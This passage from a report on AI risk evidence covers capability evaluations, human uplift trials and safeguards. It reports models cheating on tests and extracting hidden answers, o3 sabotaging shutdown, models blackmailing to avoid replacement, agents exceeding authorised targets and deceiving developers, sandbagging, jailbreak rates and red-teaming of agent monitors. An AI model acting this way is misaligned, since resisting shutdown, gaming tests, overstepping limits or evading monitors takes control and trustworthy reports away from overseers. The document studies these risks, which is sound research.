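GPT-5.6 Sol's measured task length depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. METR reports that the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test and, in one task, extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its task length was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure is unreliable because it is far above METR's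 16-hour limit for reliable estimates.

METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Assuming a 40-hour working week, this task length is over four times what the OECD's fastest scenario implied for this date.

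Progress is slower on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Deception, shutdown and actions nobody asked for

Loss of control depends on what AI systems tend to do as well as on what they can do. Researchers study these tendencies by putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and watching what it does.

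In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, had OpenAI's o3 model work through maths problems and warned it that the computer would soon shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in seven. Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair.

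Both settings were artificial. Anthropic deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and an AI office assistant would rarely find material for blackmail. o3 may also have been trying to finish its maths problems rather than to avoid being shut down, which would explain why a clear instruction made such a difference. The experiments show that models can act this way, but they don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

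The rate at which a model takes unauthorised actions can vary greatly between tests. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI used a language model to simulate the whole scenario, so nobody was harmed, but differences between the simulation and a real network may have affected Astra's behaviour.

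Both results could be correct, because a model may stay within limits in one kind of situation but not in another. Customers would think Astra was safer than its predecessor if they saw only OpenAI's test, and less safe if they saw only AISI's.

One of AISI's own tests affected real people. In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the attempts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5, without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer. The models were already taking part in a hacking exercise, as in the Hugging Face break-in, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in ordinary work.

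In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks, though they were improving in relevant areas. That judgement rested on evidence from before December 2025. Since then, models have become able to break into hardened simulated networks and complete tasks that take a person a week, and agents have attacked real companies without being told to. The judgement is out of date on hacking and on how long AI can work alone.

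The newer tests do not show that a system could stay out of human control. To do so, it would have to hide, obtain computing power and recover from attempts to remove it. Irregular found almost no progress on evading defences, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The weak results on judgement also suggest that today's agents would struggle with a long, open-ended plan. But at the current rate of progress, year-old tests are a poor basis for assessing either question.

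### How test results can mislead

A model may have seen the answers to test tasks during training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's task length fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks. METR thinks a more likely explanation is that several of the public tasks involve optimising code, which this model does especially well. With so few long tasks, it is hard to tell whether a model has seen the answers or is especially good at that kind of task.

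Old tests can also become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have appeared in its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how well the model would do against software in use today. When most models score close to 100% on a benchmark, researchers can't use it to compare them. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

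AISI has the same problem with its measure of task length in cybersecurity. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that task length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell where the model's limit was. AISI had also capped how much text the models could process on each task, so a low score can reflect the cap rather than the model's ability. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length.

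Cheating can raise a model's score without any improvement in the skill being tested. The Decoder reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests broke the rules in some runs, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Testers who read only the final scores would miss this. But real attackers don't follow rules, so a score corrected for cheating may understate how dangerous a model is.

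A sound test can still measure the wrong thing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. This is an example of the evaluation gap, which can also cause tests to understate risk. A model that fails a test when working alone may still be very useful to a criminal who helps it past the difficult step.

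Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, mainly affects tests of behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, a model behaved much worse when it wrote that the situation seemed real than when it wrote that it was probably being tested. Models can also pick up clues from their surroundings. In April 2026, an AI agent in a closed AISI test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's precautions.

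Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. A model that sabotages a shutdown has shown that it can, whereas one that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. A model could also deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging. More realistic tests and checks on a model's behaviour after release both help, but neither can rule out that a model behaves differently in rare situations.

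### Joint international tests

Most tests are in English, although people use the same models in hundreds of languages. The international network of AI institutes has tried to test models in more languages and to find out whether different countries can get comparable results.

In a pilot exercise in November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts not in a given text, and on its ability in several languages. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result.

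For the next exercise, members tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, but the gap varied by language and type of harm.

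The institutes used both people and a language model to grade the answers, and the two did not always agree. Grading errors can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a tested model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu. If the automated grader identifies 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 50% in Telugu, the tested model will appear to give harmful answers to 9% of prompts in English and 5% in Telugu. A government could then wrongly conclude that the model is safer in Telugu.

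In July 2025 the network then tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Agents are harder to compare because two runs of the same task can take very different paths. The participants focused on problems with their testing methods rather than ranking the models. So far, the joint exercises have shown more about why results differ than about how closely the institutes would agree if they all tested the same model for the same risk.

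Smaller groups can reach conclusions faster. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares its success at exploiting software flaws with that of other models, giving a 95% confidence interval for each, and finds that it trailed the leading closed American models. No Chinese institute took part, so officials in Beijing have less reason to accept the result.

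Qiao and colleagues also want countries to coordinate safety tests so that others can compare and review the evidence. But most of the 24 countries they assessed were weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in their institutions.

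## What experiments with people show

To measure how much AI affects the people who use it, researchers compare them with similar people who don't. Tests of a model on its own don't measure this, because a chatbot might write correct laboratory instructions that a beginner can't follow, or persuade a voter who returns to their earlier view within a week.

### How a randomised trial works

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance either to use AI or to join a control group without it. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar on average in age, skill and motivation. Any difference in results too large to be luck is then probably due to AI. Without random assignment, researchers can't easily tell whether chatbots improve students' marks or whether keen students just use chatbots more.

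Trials of dangerous skills measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they already have. The control group usually has the internet, because a would-be attacker has it too. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used "uplift" differently, to mean a new model's improvement over an older one, which can be measured without human participants.

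One task from a biology trial shows how to calculate uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked 153 novices to keep cells alive and growing in a laboratory. Of the 77 with AI and the internet, 53 succeeded (68.8%). Of the 76 with the internet alone, 42 did (55.3%). The uplift is the difference, 13.6 percentage points. The margin of error for a 95% interval is roughly:

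$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here *p* is each group's success rate as a fraction, and *n* is the number of people in the group. The margin is 0.152, or 15.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from about −2 to 29 points. AI might have raised the success rate a great deal or lowered it slightly. Researchers call this result "not statistically significant", which doesn't mean that AI had no effect. To halve the margin, they would need four times as many people, or about 600.

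### Breast cancer screening

A much larger Swedish trial tested an AI system built for one job, helping radiologists read breast X-rays. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. For half the women, two radiologists read each X-ray, as usual. For the other half, AI first scored the X-ray for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

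The detection rates in the first row below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the rest from Gommers and colleagues:

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

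With about 53,000 women in each group, the formula gives a difference in detection of 1.4 cancers per 1,000, plus or minus 0.9, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Breast cancer is rare at any one screening, so a trial must be very large to show such a difference reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, which was just short of statistical significance.

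The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These are often aggressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes that the trial included too few women to prove a fall. AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, so hospitals could save scarce staff time without a large rise in interval cancers.

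The trial doesn't show whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, although most were small and invasive, which suggests finding them early was useful. The software has also changed since the trial. In a study of Norwegian mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in the Swedish trial. Hospitals that buy the newer version are therefore relying on a trial of an older version that was probably less accurate.

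The risks of using AI in breast cancer screening are easier to study than most AI risks. Doctors agree on what counts as breast cancer, and Sweden already screens women regularly and records who later falls ill.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its five tasks were proxies for skills needed to make a virus, but nobody worked with a dangerous one. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions. Their only human guidance was safety training and a short course on using AI. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

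The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

This result offers limited reassurance because so few people in either group finished. With completion rates this low, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. The 95% interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

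AI also seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

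Novices trying to hack computers had similar results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, in which 157 people attempted simulated attacks with or without AI. Most of the differences between those with and without AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical skills. Half of those with AI had requests refused, so the trial measured the effect of the models together with their safeguards.

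By December 2026, newer models could take over a hardened simulated network without human help. A trial that measures how much AI helps a novice may soon miss most of the danger from this kind of attack, because the novice will have little left to do.

### Why written tests and laboratory work give different results

AI gives biology novices a much larger advantage on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet also answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

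The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing a task or watching somebody else do it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. Using AI badly can also affect results on written tasks, where Zhang found that AI working alone often did better than novices working with it.

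*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses a task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the hands-on work, and attributes more of the failure to the AI. In the original results, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made poor laboratory skills look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

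Many participants had therefore failed at a step that needs no laboratory skill, often after bad advice from AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might show more uplift. The 41% figure may be too high, though, because people who chose the right materials may also have been better in the laboratory.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. AI may also become better at teaching those skills. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a system that monitors experiments in real time and can help identify which step went wrong.

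Other trials have asked people only to write a plan, with mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial with 15 small teams that found no significant uplift, and a later one in which people with Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. A plan can score well and still fail at the first practical step, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing figures from these trials directly with laboratory results.

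This helps explain why the United Nations panel reported that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse but called the extent of the risk poorly understood. The main laboratory trial tested novices using mid-2025 models and gave them equipment and supplies that an attacker would have to obtain. It didn't test experts, who need less help and might get further with it, or employees who already have access to a secure laboratory.

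### Persuasion

Trials of persuasion can be much larger, because participants need only a computer and a few minutes. In the largest, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models could persuade nearly 77,000 British adults across more than 700 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

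The United Nations panel reports that extra training increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and that the right instructions increased it by up to 27%. After such training, small, freely available models could match the best ones. Between 15% and 40% of the claims from models optimised for persuasion were probably misinformation. False claims were as persuasive as true ones, so a campaign willing to lie has little reason to correct its chatbot.

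In a study published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot roughly two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found shifts of around ten points. The United Nations panel cites one model optimised for persuasion that moved opponents by up to 25 points.

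These points measure how strongly people favour a candidate or policy, so a 10-point shift doesn't mean that 10% of voters changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a scale of support for a candidate will probably still vote for the opponent. The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

Elections also differ from these experiments because voters aren't paid to take part and can close the chat window, and because campaigns on both sides can use chatbots. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on older methods of American campaigning, such as door-knocking and advertising. Their best estimate of these methods' persuasive effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

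A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much reach matters. Suppose that 5% of a million voters discuss the election with a partisan chatbot, that 2% of them change sides, and that 40% of those who change still hold their new view on polling day. Those 400 switched votes would move the margin by 800. If half of all voters used a chatbot with the same effect, the margin would move by 8,000 votes, or 0.8% of the total. This suggests that a slight bias in a chatbot everyone uses could matter more than a propaganda bot that few people choose to talk to.

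### Learning and overreliance

In the best-known trial on learning, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school into three groups for four maths sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with its usual books and notes, one used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and one used a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

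| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The percentages are relative, so a 17% drop would take a student from 50 marks to about 42. Many students with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answers, and they didn't realise they had learned less.

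The trial is good evidence that practice scores can hide a loss of learning, but it doesn't show that every chatbot harms students. The tutor version, which largely removed the damage, differed from the ordinary chatbot in two ways. Its instructions told it to give hints, and they contained the correct solutions, without which GPT-4 often got the maths wrong. Today's models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, but students can still ask them for the answers.

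Tutoring software can also do better than a class. Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared how much 194 physics students learned from a specially designed AI tutor and from active-learning classes. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Both this trial and the Turkish one tested students soon after the lessons, so neither measured what they remembered a year later.

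Trained professionals may lose skills too, although the evidence is weaker. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they had started using AI for some colonoscopies, they found one in only 22.4% of those they did without it. This was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. The Swedish mammography trial measured how well radiologists did with the software, but not how well they would do if it stopped working.

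### AI companions and loneliness

The United Nations panel finds that chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term, with an effect comparable to that of human contact. In one of the experiments behind this view, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did.

Over longer periods, the evidence is less clear. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters or not. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

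That last finding does not prove harm because, although the trial was randomised, participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone having a lonely month may well talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether four weeks of use made people more or less lonely overall. To find out, researchers could pay some regular users to stop for several months and compare them with others who carried on.

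The answer would matter to many people, since at least 24% of American adults use AI chatbots for therapy or companionship, according to the United Nations panel. The answer could also differ between users. A widower who talks to a chatbot at night may have nobody else to call, while a teenager might be skipping time with friends to do so.

### Limits that the trials share

Companies release new models faster than researchers can complete trials. One organiser of the biology trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The organiser thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and proposes about two large trials a year to check whether quicker written tests are still a good guide.

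An experiment can compare people using a new AI model with people using an older one. This avoids the need for a control group without AI, which is getting harder to arrange. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Such a comparison can't measure how much the older model already helped.

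The developer of Beam, a new model, used the same approach for biological risk. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used Beam and ten used the downloadable model Kimi K3 to plan how to make a dangerous virus. This is the right comparison for judging what Beam's release would add, but the participants had only five hours and did no laboratory work, and with 20 people the results were not statistically significant.

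Volunteers can also differ from the people who might use AI to cause harm. In the biology trial, 81% were undergraduates and half studied biology or a related subject. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. A terrorist might have less education but much more time and determination, so we can't tell whether the trial overstates or understates the danger.

Researchers can't ethically test the worst outcomes directly, for example by asking volunteers to make a lethal virus or assigning suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage them. Even if such trials were acceptable, rare harms would be hard to detect. At the worldwide suicide rate, a trial as large as the Swedish one would have, on average, about five suicides in each group in a year. Even if a chatbot doubled the risk, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

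Most of the large trials took place in the United States, Britain or Sweden. Exceptions include the trial at the Turkish school and a World Bank trial in Nigeria, published in 2025. In the Nigerian trial, students who attended a six-week after-school programme with a chatbot and teachers did better in English than those who did not. The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot.

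## What is known about whether safeguards work

In RAND's hacking trial, AI models refused requests from half of the people using them, so their safeguards were clearly operating, but the trial couldn't show whether those refusals would have stopped a real attack. For most other safeguards against AI risks, too, companies can easily show that the safeguard exists, and researchers can often test whether it works under controlled conditions, but hardly anyone has measured whether it reduces real-world harm.

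### Labels on AI-generated images

A label on an AI-generated image can be a visible notice, a record attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the pixels that software can detect but people can't see.

Labels for AI-generated content are already in use. Google said in May 2025 that its SynthID watermark was already in more than ten billion images, videos and other files. Qiao and colleagues note that China is among the countries that require labels on AI-generated content. China's rules took effect in September 2025.

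Tests of how well labels survive are less encouraging. In a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the winning team removed about 96% of the watermarks with almost no loss of image quality. They were experts trying hard to remove them, though, and a good watermark usually survives ordinary cropping or compression. Watermarks are therefore less effective against fraudsters than with people who aren't trying to hide anything.

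A label that survives helps only if people see it. In 2025 the news site Indicator posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

Viewers who see an AI label may doubt true content as well as false. In a study published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it, whether it was true or false, though the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. If images work the same way, labels also make honest users of AI somewhat less credible.

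Labels on AI images can fail at several steps, and the losses compound. In a made-up example, if 80% of AI images came from tools that add a label, 60% of those labels survived, platforms displayed half of the surviving labels, and 30% of viewers noticed the label and acted on it, the label would make a difference about 7% of the time.

There is no good estimate of how much fraud or abuse labels have prevented. A fraudster who sends a fake photograph privately can choose a tool that adds no label. A teenager whose classmates share a fake nude suffers even if everyone knows it is fake. Researchers could learn more by comparing losses to impersonation in China before and after its labelling rules took effect in September 2025 with the trend in a similar country that had no such rules.

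Software for detecting unlabelled fakes does much worse outside the laboratory. When researchers tested freely available detectors on deepfakes that circulated in 2024, a standard accuracy score for images was 45% lower than on older test sets. Even a good detector can flag more real images than fakes when fakes are rare. If one image in 100 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real images, only about 16% of the images it flags will be fake.

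### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters, which are separate models that check the user's requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic tested its filters in early 2025 with 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%.

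A low success rate per prompt offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of working, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Companies can reduce this risk by closing an account after a few suspicious requests. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, 339 people tried to beat the filters, and four got through all eight levels.

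AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, but this had become much harder for some models. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of bypassing one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The added difficulty probably deters casual users, but nobody knows how many would-be attackers have given up, because someone refused by one chatbot can try another or use a search engine. The number of accounts a company reports banning reflects how active its safety team is and doesn't measure how much harm it has prevented.

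### Patches and proofs

AI can help defenders find flaws in software, but users are protected only once they install the fix. Microsoft released a fix for one Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using, while mass attacks typically began within five days. AI could lengthen the time to fix flaws if it finds them faster than small organisations can install fixes.

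Formal verification avoids some flaws altogether. Programmers write a precise specification of what the software must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a computer, have been tested both with and without it. By 2011, researchers at the University of Utah had found more than 325 errors in mainstream compilers. They also spent about six years of computer time testing CompCert, a partly verified compiler, and found errors only in the unverified parts.

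A mathematical proof that software meets its specification is unusually strong evidence that a safeguard works in tests. But the proof covers only what is in the specification, and it doesn't help if an employee gives away a password. AI models can now write many such proofs, which used to take experts years, so verified software may become common enough for researchers to check whether attackers break into it less often.

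### Monitoring AI agents

Developers also monitor AI agents, usually with another model that reads an agent's actions and reasoning and alerts staff or blocks a step. OpenAI restored limited internal access to some of its agents after testing new safeguards, and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

That is mildly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many times the agents ran and how many cases the monitors missed. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* independent runs, its rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 1,000 runs with no detected circumvention, the rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the monitors catch only half of all cases.

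Attacking monitors is the best way to find out what they miss. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week attempt by two researchers with deep access. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It has since begun to monitor all such runs for its most capable models. The exercise was more useful than most evaluations because it improved a safeguard, but it didn't measure how often real agents evade monitoring.

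### Restricted access and downloadable models

A company can also limit who may use a model. The United Nations panel reports that leading developers have begun restricting models that exceed their own risk thresholds. For example, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. This doesn't depend on recognising each dangerous request, but it keeps the model from defenders who weren't selected. It works only until somebody else releases an equally capable model.

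The limits of safeguards are more serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous weakness, its developer can add a filter for every user the same day, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also undo the model's refusal training.

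The same openness has large benefits. The United Nations panel gives examples from poorer countries, where developers have adapted open models to predict crop yields and read medical images. Outsiders can also inspect an open model without asking its developer's permission.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmarks that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If organisations used that head start to fix flaws at the rate Verizon measured, about a third would remain after three months and a tenth after six. In practice more would remain, because the last computers are usually the hardest to update.

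Some safeguards can keep working after a model has been downloaded. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from models' training data, so that the models never learned the material. The safeguard withstood attempts to teach them the material using up to 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of relevant text, and the models' other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. They were small, so the method needs testing on much larger ones.

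### Company safety frameworks

Developers use safety frameworks to set out how they will choose among safeguards. These frameworks typically describe which dangerous capabilities a company will test for, what result would count as crossing a threshold, and what the company will then do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such initiatives are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

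A published framework shows that a company has a plan, but we need cases in which the plan changed a decision to know whether it matters. In 2025, for example, some companies added safeguards because they could not rule out helping novices make biological weapons. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, also quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Kolter did not say in that testimony what the committee was worried about, so we can't tell whether either delay prevented any harm.

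Thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If two informed groups can disagree about whether the same models have crossed a threshold, it is a poor trigger for automatic action.

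### Assessors inside the companies

METR could reach that judgement because Anthropic had shown it a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. Outside evaluators used to get access mainly to finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

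In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team of six METR staff, who work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

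OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

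| Assessor at OpenAI | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; METR sets its own priorities within it | Can publish independently, subject to redactions and delays |
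| Transluce | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

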